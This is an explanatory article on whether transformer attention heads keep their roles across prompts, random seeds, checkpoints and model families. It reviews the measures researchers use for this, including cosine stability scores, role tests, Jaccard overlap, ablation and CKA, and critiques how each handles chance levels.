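# How stable attention heads are across model generations and training recipes

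## Attention heads and what counts as the same head

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind nearly all current large language models. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on that token and each earlier one, then passes on a mixture of information from them. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still studied because it is small and open, has 144 heads. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model, has 1,024.

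Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, have identified what some of these heads do. Such a finding usually comes from one set of trained weights. Developers frequently retrain, fine-tune and replace their models, so it matters whether a head found in one model is still there in the next. The answer depends a good deal on what "the same head" means.

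### The computation inside a layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in, so after layer ℓ the vector is the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far:

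x_ℓ = x_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and later layers can use the output of earlier layers only by reading the sum. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that one can mostly fold this step into the neighbouring matrices. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

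An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Write X for the residual stream with one row per token. A head has four weight matrices, and it uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value for each token: Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The head divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors (often 64 or 128), and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Those weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the value vectors, and the fourth matrix, W_O, projects the result back into the residual stream:

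head(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V W_O

Suppose a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 4, 1 and 1. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, so the head mostly passes on the first token's value. In models that predict the next token, a mask keeps the weight on later tokens at zero. The division by √d comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer. Without it, this kind of attention performed worse than another method when d was large.

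The formula splits into two halves. Only W_Q and W_K enter the attention pattern, through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, so this "QK" half determines where the head attends. What the head writes from there depends on W_VW_O, the "OV" half. The halves can vary independently. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and raise its probability as the next word. They also found two heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the probability. Someone comparing only attention patterns could easily mistake one kind for the other.

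### What heads do

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The same sentence serves to illustrate most of the head roles that come up in work on stability:

- A *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one just before it, so from "gave" to the second "John".
- A *duplicate-token head* attends from the second "John" to the first "John".
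- An *induction head* attends from the second "John" to "went", the token that followed "John" last time.
- A *retrieval head* works over long texts. If one sentence in a long document recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and a question asks for that recommendation, the head attends to "sandwich" in the document as the model writes "sandwich".
- An *attention sink* is a head's habit of putting most of its weight on the first token, here "When", whatever the text says.

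Induction heads have the strictest definition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar and meaning cannot help. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. To do this, it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector at "went" then carries the information "comes after John", which the induction head can match when "John" appears again. A set of components that carry out a computation together is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads for the "Mary and John" sentences.

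*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies retrieval heads by planting a sentence in a long text and asking the model to repeat it. A head copies a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the planted sentence as the model writes it. The head's score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. Heads that score above 0.1 count as retrieval heads, and only 3 to 6 percent of heads in the tested models do.

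Attention sinks arise because softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1. A head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first token as an outlet for the surplus. Sink strength varies between heads in the same model. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1.

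Tests that label a head's role measure some quantity and apply a cutoff, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does with several attention statistics, so a head can lose its label when its score falls just below the cutoff. Many tests also measure only attention. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head needs the right attention pattern to do a given job, but that having the pattern does not prove it does the job.

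### Why head numbers mean nothing between separate models

Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, for example head 9 in layer 9. This identifies a head within one model, but the head number carries no information between two separately trained models. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping all four matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer therefore leaves the model's output exactly the same on every input. Li and Shen (2026) set out the argument formally in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. With 12 heads, a layer of GPT-2 small has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings, and the whole model has about 10^104, and training from a random start favors none of them.

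When two models are aligned, each head has to be moved as a whole, so *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) does not allow features to be shuffled between heads. Newer architectures restrict the reordering slightly more. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, so any reordering has to keep each group together.

The weights within each head can also change without affecting what the head computes. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by the inverse transpose of that matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged, and W_V and W_O can be changed in a similar way. Some methods of encoding token positions restrict these changes, but two heads that compute the same thing can generally have entirely different raw weights. Comparing heads across models therefore requires matching them by something these changes don't affect. Li and Shen compare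 the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, after rotating one model's residual stream to align with the other's, and choose the pairing with the smallest total distance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compare attention patterns on the same prompts, so that rows and columns represent the same tokens in both models. They pair each head with the most similar one in the same layer of the other model and average the similarities of these best matches to get a stability score.

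Unlike the heads within a layer, layers run in sequence, so reordering them generally changes what the model computes. Layer numbers are still only a rough guide to which heads correspond across models. In Pythia-14M, the smallest of the Pythia models that Trott examined, previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 under some random seeds and in layer 4 under others.

Heads can be matched by index between two checkpoints of the same training run. Each training step changes the weights slightly but leaves every head in its slot, so head 7 of layer 3 late in training developed from head 7 of layer 3 earlier on. The head's function may have changed between the checkpoints, but that would be a real change rather than an artifact of numbering.

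### Five meanings of "stable"

Researchers studying head stability ask at least five questions, which differ in what changes, what carries over and how the heads can be paired.

| What changes | What carries over | How to pair heads |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | All the weights | By index |
| The checkpoint within one run | Weights from the earlier checkpoint | By index |
| The random seed (a refit) | Architecture, data and settings, but no weights | By a matching rule |
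| Post-training, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The base model's weights | By index |
| The model family or release | Sometimes weights, sometimes very little | By index if the new model inherits weights and keeps the same layout of heads; otherwise by a matching rule or by role |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Wu and colleagues found 12 retrieval heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B that were active in every context they tried. This shows stability across prompts, but not whether a Llama retrained from a new seed would have 12 such heads, or where they would be.

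The last row of the table needs the most care, because some releases are further training of an earlier model and others start from random weights. A further-trained model inherits its heads, so similarity shows that the extra training mostly left them unchanged. A model trained from random weights has to learn its heads again, so similarity there would show that separate training runs tend to produce similar heads, which is a much stronger finding. Wu and colleagues report good evidence of inheritance, with retrieval scores correlating above 0.8 between base models and their descendants, including chat and long-context versions. Between families the correlation is below 0.1, which they attribute to different pretraining recipes. But if the correlation pairs heads by layer and number, it would be close to zero even for two families with identical retrieval heads in different positions, so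 the low figure is little evidence of whether families relearn similar heads.

It also helps to say in what respect two heads are the same, since they can match in one respect and differ in another. Trott lists five: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. For example, previous-token heads in the Pythia models appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps under every seed, but the layer they appeared in varied much more.

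Engineers use "training stability" to mean that the loss (the model's prediction error) falls without spiking or diverging. This is not evidence of stable heads, because fifty refits can all train smoothly and still end up with different heads. Unstable training and unstable heads may have a common cause, though. Bali and colleagues found that heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights, and earlier work had linked growing weights to training failures.

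### Strong and weak universality

All five questions build on an older one about whether networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal parts. In interpretability research, the claim that they do is called the universality hypothesis. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong and a weak form. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share only common principles, which each model implements in its own somewhat arbitrary parts. For heads, the strong form predicts that a refit contains a counterpart of each head, while the weak form predicts the same kind of solution, perhaps spread over different heads.

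Chughtai and colleagues tested this on small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The simplest case is addition on a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles and reading off the result, and it can do so at many different frequencies. The networks consistently learned a general version of this algorithm, but the random seed affected which variants they used, how many, and in what order they learned them. The researchers considered this compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Their main network had no attention heads, though, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

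The dispute has continued. Other researchers reported that networks trained on the same clock arithmetic learned wholly unrelated circuits, which would be evidence against even the weak form. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these circuits build representations with the same geometry. Whether two solutions count as different depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared.

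The strong and weak forms differ in how far findings about one model carry over to others. If the strong form held, researchers could build a catalogue of heads and look for each entry in every new model. Under the weak form, finding name movers in GPT-2 small is a reason to look for them in other models, but researchers would have to search each model afresh. Trott considers the objection that automated tools will make such searches easy and the question moot. He replies that even with many models mapped separately, researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other and in what way.

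In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test the weak form in real language models without matching any heads. They make variants of a model by altering components that play no part in a task, then check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of another model. The two models count as running the same algorithm if this check cannot tell them apart. On the "Mary and John" task, agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Pythia-160M could apparently stand in for Pythia-2.8B, a model more than 15 times its size, but GPT-2 could not stand in for Pythia. Two of the cross-family pairs agreed more than the rest, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. The comparison also does not isolate a cause for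 the difference between families, because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data, tokeniser and architecture.

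## How the similarity of two heads is measured

Sun and Toneva compared whole models, so they didn't need to match individual heads. To tell whether a head has a counterpart in another model, researchers need to measure how similar two heads are. Some compare attention patterns. Others test each head for a role, or switch heads off and see what the model can no longer do. These methods can give different results for the same heads, and some of that difference comes from the methods rather than the models.

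### The stability score

Bali and colleagues chose one refit as the "anchor" and looked for a counterpart to each of its heads in every other refit. For their main set of 100 prompts, they asked ChatGPT for unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens, including dialogue, recipes and code snippets.

Take a head h in the anchor and a head g in the same layer of another refit. For one prompt p, write out each head's attention pattern as a single long list of numbers, row after row, and call the two lists a and b. The similarity of the heads on that prompt is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

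s_p(h, g) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only when the patterns are identical. The second step averages over the prompt set P:

s(h, g) = (1/|P|) Σ_p s_p(h, g)

The third step repeats the comparison for every head in that layer of refit n and keeps the highest value:

s_n(h) = max_g s(h, g)

The last step averages these best matches over the other N − 1 refits, which gives the stability score:

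S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n s_n(h)

Suppose there are three refits and head h is in the first. If its best match scores 0.74 in the second refit and 0.62 in the third, its stability score is the mean, 0.68. Bali and colleagues trained 50 refits of each of their smaller designs but five of each GPT-2 small design. A stability score for a GPT-2 small head therefore averages four comparisons, while a score for a head in a smaller design averages 49.

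The third step searches all the heads in a layer, so their order doesn't matter. Several heads can also match the same head. If the anchor has five near-identical heads in a layer and the other refit has only one of that kind, all five can match it and score well. A one-to-one assignment would give an equal or lower average.

Bali and colleagues also ran a variant in which h can match any head in any layer. Scores rose slightly, as they expected with more candidates, and most best matches still came from the same layer or one nearby. The variant matters for heads like the previous-token heads that Trott found in different layers under different seeds. A same-layer search would count such a head as missing even if it had shifted by only one layer.

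Best-match comparison of heads predates this score. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) paired each head with its closest partner by Pearson correlation, among other measures. Searching for the best match makes a large difference. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compared heads in different layers of the same model. Pairing them by number gave no higher similarity than pairing them at random, but pairing each with its most similar head restored the similarity.

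There is no need to search for matching heads when a model inherits its weights from another. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) compares a model that handles images and text with the language model it was built on, computing the same flattened cosine head by head.

### Why unrelated heads can score well

A simple calculation, not a published finding, shows how far the cosine can mislead. A pure attention-sink head puts all its weight on the first token in every row, while a pure previous-token head puts all its weight on the token before. On a prompt of n tokens, the two heads agree in the first two rows and have no overlap in the rest. The first row is the same for every head because the first token can attend only to itself. The second row matches because the token before the second token is the first.

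The dot product of the flattened patterns is therefore 2. Each pattern contains n ones and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √n. The cosine is then 2/n, which is 0.67 for three tokens, 0.40 for five and 0.04 for fifty. The two heads have unrelated functions, but they look moderately similar on a five-token prompt.

At 15 to 80 tokens, the length of the main prompt set, this particular overlap is small (0.13 at most). Partial sinks are a bigger problem because their effect does not fade with length. Suppose two heads each put a share w of their weight on the first token and the rest on a single other token, never the same one. Ignoring the first few rows, their cosine is

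w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

With half the weight on the first token, this gives a cosine of 0.50, and with 80 percent it gives 0.94. Two heads could send their remaining 20 percent to entirely different tokens and still score as nearly identical. This matters because sinks are common. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) classed between 58 and 81 percent of heads in three fully trained models as first-token heads. Those models are much larger than the ones Bali and colleagues trained, so the share may differ in the smaller models. One could drop the first column and rescale the rest before taking the cosine, but this would amplify noise in rows where little weight remains.

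Diffuse heads also have a higher minimum similarity to other heads. In a five-token prompt, a head that spreads its weight evenly over all available tokens has a cosine of 0.68 with any head that always picks a single token. With fifty tokens, the cosine is still 0.30.

Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 and found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew. They attribute the fall to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. That may well explain part of it, but some of the fall comes from the measure itself, because the automatic agreement in the first rows raises the score of imperfect matches less as n grows. Two identical heads would score 1 at every length. The measure's contribution is hard to determine because the lengths count words separated by spaces, not tokens. Words often split into several tokens, and the software adds a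 start token by default, so a "5-token" prompt probably has at least six tokens. For the pure sink and previous-token heads, that lowers the cosine from 0.40 to at most 0.33.

The score also covers only the QK half of a head, so it ignores what the head writes into the residual stream.

### The best of many candidates

One head in the other refit will always be the closest match to h, even if none is a real counterpart, and its similarity to h will tend to be higher when more heads are searched. Suppose the similarities between h and a set of unrelated heads are normally distributed with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. The best of 8 such candidates averages about 0.44, the best of 16 about 0.48, and the best of 64, which is every head in a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, about 0.53.

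Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse the same problem in studies that compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair. For unrelated networks, they show that the expected maximum over M comparisons is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance similarity, σ describes its spread and C is a constant. The growth is slow, but it means that a raw score from a model with 16 heads per layer is not directly comparable with one from a model with 8.

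To measure the chance level and correct for it, they shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, recompute the whole statistic, including the maximum, and repeat this many times. They take a high percentile of the shuffled results, c, as the new zero and rescale a raw score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to 0 if s is below c. With c at 0.53, a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.36.

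One possible baseline for attention heads is to compare h's pattern on one prompt with g's pattern on a different prompt of equal length. Any remaining similarity must come from attention that doesn't depend on the text, such as attention sinks. Previous-token attention doesn't depend on the text either, so this baseline would treat the similarity between two genuine previous-token heads as chance. It would be most useful reported next to the raw score.

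Work on neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks, uses a different baseline. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured each neuron's correlation with its best match in other refits, then subtracted the correlation with its best match in a randomly rotated version of the same layer. The difference is called the excess correlation. The rotation keeps roughly the same information in the layer but scrambles which neuron carries it, so a positive excess is evidence that individual neurons correspond and not just layers. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium had an excess above 0.5. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later applied the same correction at several checkpoints. A version for heads could use random mixtures of the attention patterns in a layer.

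The stability score has no correction of this kind. *Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) includes a proof that two random heads should have low attention similarity, but random heads are too easy a baseline because trained heads share attention sinks and other patterns.

The chance level probably also varies between layers, because where all the heads in a layer look alike, almost any candidate will be a good match. Bali and colleagues measured how much each head resembles the others in its layer, and found the least resemblance in the middle layers. Stability was also lowest there, so part of that dip may reflect a lower chance level. They report resemblance and stability separately and don't subtract one from the other.

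Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating a maximum can erase a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, a measure of agreement with vision models rose with model size (a trend of 0.68), but calibrating the maximum over layers changed the trend to −0.85. The chance level of the maximum had grown with the effective dimension of the representations. When the layers were fixed, the calibrated trend with language-model size kept its sign. For heads, this suggests reporting calibrated scores for both the best match and a fixed pair, perhaps chosen on separate prompts.

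### Testing for a role

Role tests set aside the full attention pattern and measure how strongly a head does one particular thing. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests for induction with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each has some filler, a random pair of tokens A B, more filler, and then A again. At the second A, the target is B. The head's selectivity compares its attention to the target with what even attention would give:

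selectivity = (attention to the target positions) / (1/(T − k))

Here T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. Xu computes this for six kinds of target: induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, the current token itself, and a few tokens shortly before it. A head needs a selectivity of 30 to get a label. It needs 50 to count as part of the induction circuit and 100 to count as part of the previous-token circuit.

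By this formula, a head that puts 20 percent of its weight on B scores 51 and just qualifies for the induction circuit. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, a head with the same weight on B would score 200, so a threshold set on one test can be reused only on tests with sequences of similar length.

The formula also caps selectivity at 255 for these sequences, since attention cannot exceed 1. Yet Xu reports previous-token values between a million and ten million. The calculation must have divided by something far smaller than 1/(T − k), presumably the weight the head put on other tokens. Such ratios can become extremely large. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by their attention to a relevant document divided by their attention to irrelevant ones. In Qwen3-4B, the top-ranked heads reached a search quality of 18.0,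 compared with 52.4 for heads chosen by a score with an upper limit. A head could reach the top just by giving the irrelevant documents almost no attention, even if it gave the relevant one very little.

Thresholds need evidence behind them. Xu ran the induction test with randomly chosen targets to measure how much selectivity arises by chance. In the checkpoint study, the 99th percentile of these chance values stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 throughout the training of Pythia 1B, while the maximum varied between 7 and 768. A single cutoff for the whole training run can therefore be based on the percentile but not on the maximum.

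A head can also have more than one role. In models where most heads are sinks, labelling each head by its strongest role hides induction heads that also attend heavily to the first token. Xu therefore screens all heads for one role at a time, so a head can have two labels.

Heads are labeled as retrieval heads using the copying score described earlier, on which a head that copies four tokens of a ten-token planted sentence scores 0.4. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the cutoff for the label as adjustable. Wu and colleagues found that between 45 and 73 percent of heads never copied anything and scored 0. Another 25 to 52 percent scored between 0 and 0.1, so lowering the cutoff from 0.1 could add many retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test can also miss heads that find a relevant passage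 without copying it word for word.

Role tests have a large advantage over comparing attention patterns because they work between models with different tokenisers. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, wrote each test as plain text and kept only those that fitted within every model's length limit. Every model then received the same texts, though each split them into tokens differently.

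### Comparing lists of heads

A role test produces a list of heads, and the usual way to compare two lists is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap of two lists of heads is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have no heads in common. Two lists of a and b heads, picked at random from H heads, share ab/H heads on average. For example, random lists of 42 and 47 heads among 1,024 share about 1.9, so their Jaccard overlap by chance is about 0.02.

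That baseline assumes that the heads could be in any layer. If both lists came from the same 8 layers of a 32-layer model, they would share 7.7 heads by chance, an overlap of about 0.09. A fairer baseline shuffles heads only within each layer. Bayram does this when testing whether retrieval heads differ from other heads, because treating 1,024 heads as independent had made an effect in Llama 2 7B look significant when it wasn't.

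The overlap between two lists of heads cannot reach 1 if the lists differ in length. In Pythia 1B, Xu's induction test finds three heads at a cutoff of 50 and six at a cutoff of 30. The six include the original three, so the overlap is 0.5, even though only the cutoff changed.

Jaccard overlap also only works if head numbers correspond between the models, so a value close to chance between separately trained models is little evidence that their heads have different roles. *LEMON* (2026) compares a signal associated with hallucination across the 32 × 32 grids of heads in two models and reports a correlation by position of 0.04, which suggests that head numbers carry over very little.

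Which heads are identified can depend as much on the test as on the model. Bayram looked for retrieval heads with two tests. One measures how often a head's highest attention weight lands on the planted text just before the model answers. The other supplies the correct answer and measures how much attention goes from the answer's tokens back to the planted text. The Jaccard overlap between equally long lists from the two tests was 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B, which means that the two lists shared about 36 percent of their heads in Qwen and about 64 percent in OLMo.

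By comparison, running one of these tests on OLMo-2-7B at two levels of numerical precision gave an overlap of 0.95. Most of the gap between 0.47 and 1 therefore comes from the tests' different definitions of a retrieval head rather than from rounding. A study that used one test on an older model and the other on its successor could report that many retrieval heads had changed when none had.

Tran and colleagues found even less agreement among the highest-scoring heads. They compared the top eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B from three tests: the copying test, a test of attention to relevant documents, and their own test, which also penalises attention to irrelevant documents. The top eight from their test shared three heads with the relevant-documents test and none with the copying test. Sampling noise explains little of this, since repeating their test on fresh samples kept 7.3 of the 8 heads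 on average. With 64 heads per list, their test shared 53 heads with the relevant-documents test and 30 with the copying test, so the tests agree much better on a broad group than on which heads rank highest.

### Switching heads off

Attention patterns and role labels both provide correlational evidence. To learn whether a head matters for a task, researchers ablate it, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure how much worse the model performs. This measurement needs a control, because removing any group of heads from an important layer may harm performance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu uses two controls, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers and removing all the heads in those layers.

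Bayram found that zeroing the 87 retrieval heads identified in OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy at recalling a planted passphrase from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 random other heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B the same procedure cut accuracy only to 0.58, so that model can still recall the passphrase more than half the time without the heads on its list.

When removing a head does no damage, the result is harder to interpret. Other heads may take over, as Wang and colleagues found with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, or the task may be too easy for a small loss to show. Bayram also tried a milder intervention on Qwen2.5-14B, removing only part of the position signal from its retrieval heads. Doing this to 30 percent of the heads lowered accuracy by 0.045, which looks like almost no effect, but doing it to all of them lowered accuracy by 0.975.

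Ablation can also reveal heads that a role test misses. In the checkpoint study, Xu found heads that had lost their induction pattern and become duplicate-token heads but still mattered for the induction task.

If removing either of two heads lowers accuracy by the same amount, that is only weak evidence that they do the same job, since different failures can lower accuracy equally. Bali and colleagues used ablation to test whether the less stable heads in the anchor were also the more important ones. They did not check whether removing a head had the same effect as removing its best match in another refit.

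### Comparing whole layers

The residual stream has no heads to pair up, so researchers need another kind of measure for it. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Give both models the same m inputs, and for each model make an m × m table of how similar its internal vectors for every two inputs are. Centre each table by removing its row and column averages. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, with K̄_A and K̄_B for the centred tables, CKA is

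CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

This is the same cosine as in the stability score, applied to tables of inputs instead of attention patterns. The cosine stays the same if all of a model's vectors are rotated together or scaled by the same factor. The two models' vectors can also have different numbers of dimensions. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses this measure partly because earlier tests had shown that it reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds, where several other measures fail.

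However, CKA can understate the similarity of models that differ by something other than a rotation or a rescaling. It can also overstate similarity, because its chance level rises with the length of the vectors relative to the number of inputs, as Gröger and colleagues show. For purely random vectors of length d and m inputs, the simplest version of CKA has an expected value of roughly d/(m + d). With vectors of length 512, that is 0.84 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 5,000. Real representations use far fewer independent directions than their length allows, so their chance level should be lower. But two studies with different numbers of inputs can still get different values for equally similar layers.

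Bali and colleagues compare CKA for the residual stream with the stability score for heads and conclude that the residual stream is more stable. They may be right, but the two measures have different chance levels, and neither is corrected for chance. A CKA of 0.9 and a head score of 0.7 are therefore not enough on their own to show a difference in stability.

CKA can also compare attention. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* puts the attention weights of all the heads in a layer into one table, with a row for each pair of words and a column for each head, and uses CKA to compare the tables of two layers. This works without pairing heads, even when the layers have different numbers of them, but it does not show which head changed.

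The table below sets out what each measure can be used for.

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses | Different tokenisers or head counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability score, same layer | Attention patterns on the same prompts | What heads write; heads that moved to another layer; raised by sinks, short prompts and large candidate pools | Needs the same tokeniser; head counts can differ, but a larger pool raises scores |
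| Stability score, any layer | The same, searching the whole model | What heads write; raised further by the larger pool | As above |
| Cosine by head number | Attention patterns of heads in the same slot | What heads write; roles that moved to another slot | Needs the same tokeniser, the same head layout and inherited weights |
| Selectivity | Attention to a chosen target | What heads write; depends on cutoff and text length | Works if each model gets equivalent test sequences |
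| Retrieval score | Word-for-word copying from a long text | Retrieval by meaning; depends on the cutoff | Works if the models read the same plain text |
| Jaccard overlap | Two lists of heads | Near misses; the same role in a different slot | Tokenisers can differ; head numbers must correspond |
| Ablation | The loss on a task without certain heads | Backup heads; how the heads do the job | Works on a shared task, with a random control in each model |
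| CKA | How a whole layer arranges the same inputs | Which heads changed; chance level depends on vector length and sample size | Head counts can differ; with different tokenisers, needs one vector per text |

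## Whether a head keeps its role from one prompt to another

The simplest case is a single model with fixed weights. Heads can be matched by number, so any difference between two measurements must come from the prompts or the test. Even then, heads keep their roles only partly, to a degree that depends on what changes in the prompt.

### New words in the same task

One mild way to change a prompt is to replace its words but keep the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture weighted by how often each word appears in the training data. They drew three fresh sets of prompts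 for each of the five conditions.

They labeled each head by its average attention from the last token of the prompt. A previous-token head had to put more than 0.20 of its weight on the token before, and a sink more than 0.30 on the first token. An "induction" head had to put more than 0.15 on the earlier occurrence of the current token, which matches the duplicate-token head described above. Most heads without a dominant pattern counted as diffuse. The labels agreed across draws for 77 to 87 percent of heads.

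Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most heads have one of two labels. In Pythia-1.4B, 67 percent are sinks and 27 percent are diffuse. Two random labellings with the same mix of roles would agree on about 52 percent of heads in that model, and on about 31 percent in the smallest one. The overall figure also barely reflects changes in rare roles. Only about seven of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B have the induction label, so if all seven lost it, overall agreement would fall by less than two percentage points.

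Some of the labels probably changed because a small change in a head's score moved it across a cutoff. Halving or doubling the thresholds changes between 7 and 35 percent of labels, so many heads must lie close to one.

The study mainly examines circuits. To find them, the researchers used an automated method that goes through the connections between components and drops each one that barely affects the output. This gave them 75 circuits, one for each combination of model, condition and draw. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections in two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band therefore differ almost as much as circuits from different bands, so the 0.366 alone doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

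The small remaining gap is statistically reliable, so the researchers tested whether it matters. They added the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all five conditions. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the circuits look different but do the same computation, and that the discovery method picks one of many workable sets of connections each time it runs. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result.

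Such a null result could also mean that the tests are too weak to find a real difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task where a token at the start of the prompt sets one of two rules: copy from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed two distinct routes, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

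The variation also differed by head role. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend to the word to be copied belonged to the core shared by every condition. The connections specific to one band disproportionately involved sinks and diffuse heads. For this task, the copying heads are therefore much more consistent than comparing whole circuits suggests.

### Retrieval heads from one token to the next

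The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues is an average, so a head that scores 0.4 fails their copying test for 60 percent of the planted tokens. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heads at each token. They planted a random identifier string in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a head as active at a given step if it passed the same test for the token the model wrote at that step.

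In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, with a standard deviation of nearly 8. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps had a Jaccard overlap of 0.28. Across five models, the overlap ranged from 0.28 to 0.51. Over the whole experiment, 238 of Llama's 1,024 heads were active at least once.

Part of this turnover comes from the changing size of the set. If 13 heads are active at one step and 6 at the next, the overlap cannot exceed 0.46 even if all 6 were active before. The all-or-nothing criterion also adds to the turnover, because a head drops out when its weight on another token becomes even slightly higher.

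Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads. The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.35, and it fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100. But 0.12 is close to the maximum of 0.13, because there are only 13 active heads and the two sets together always contain at least 100. On average, at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were on the longer list. The same calculation gives 89 to 99 percent for the other four models. This contradicts the paper's interpretation that even a broad fixed list misses most of the active heads. At each token the model seems to use a different selection from a fairly stable pool, which in Llama's case is about a tenth of its heads.

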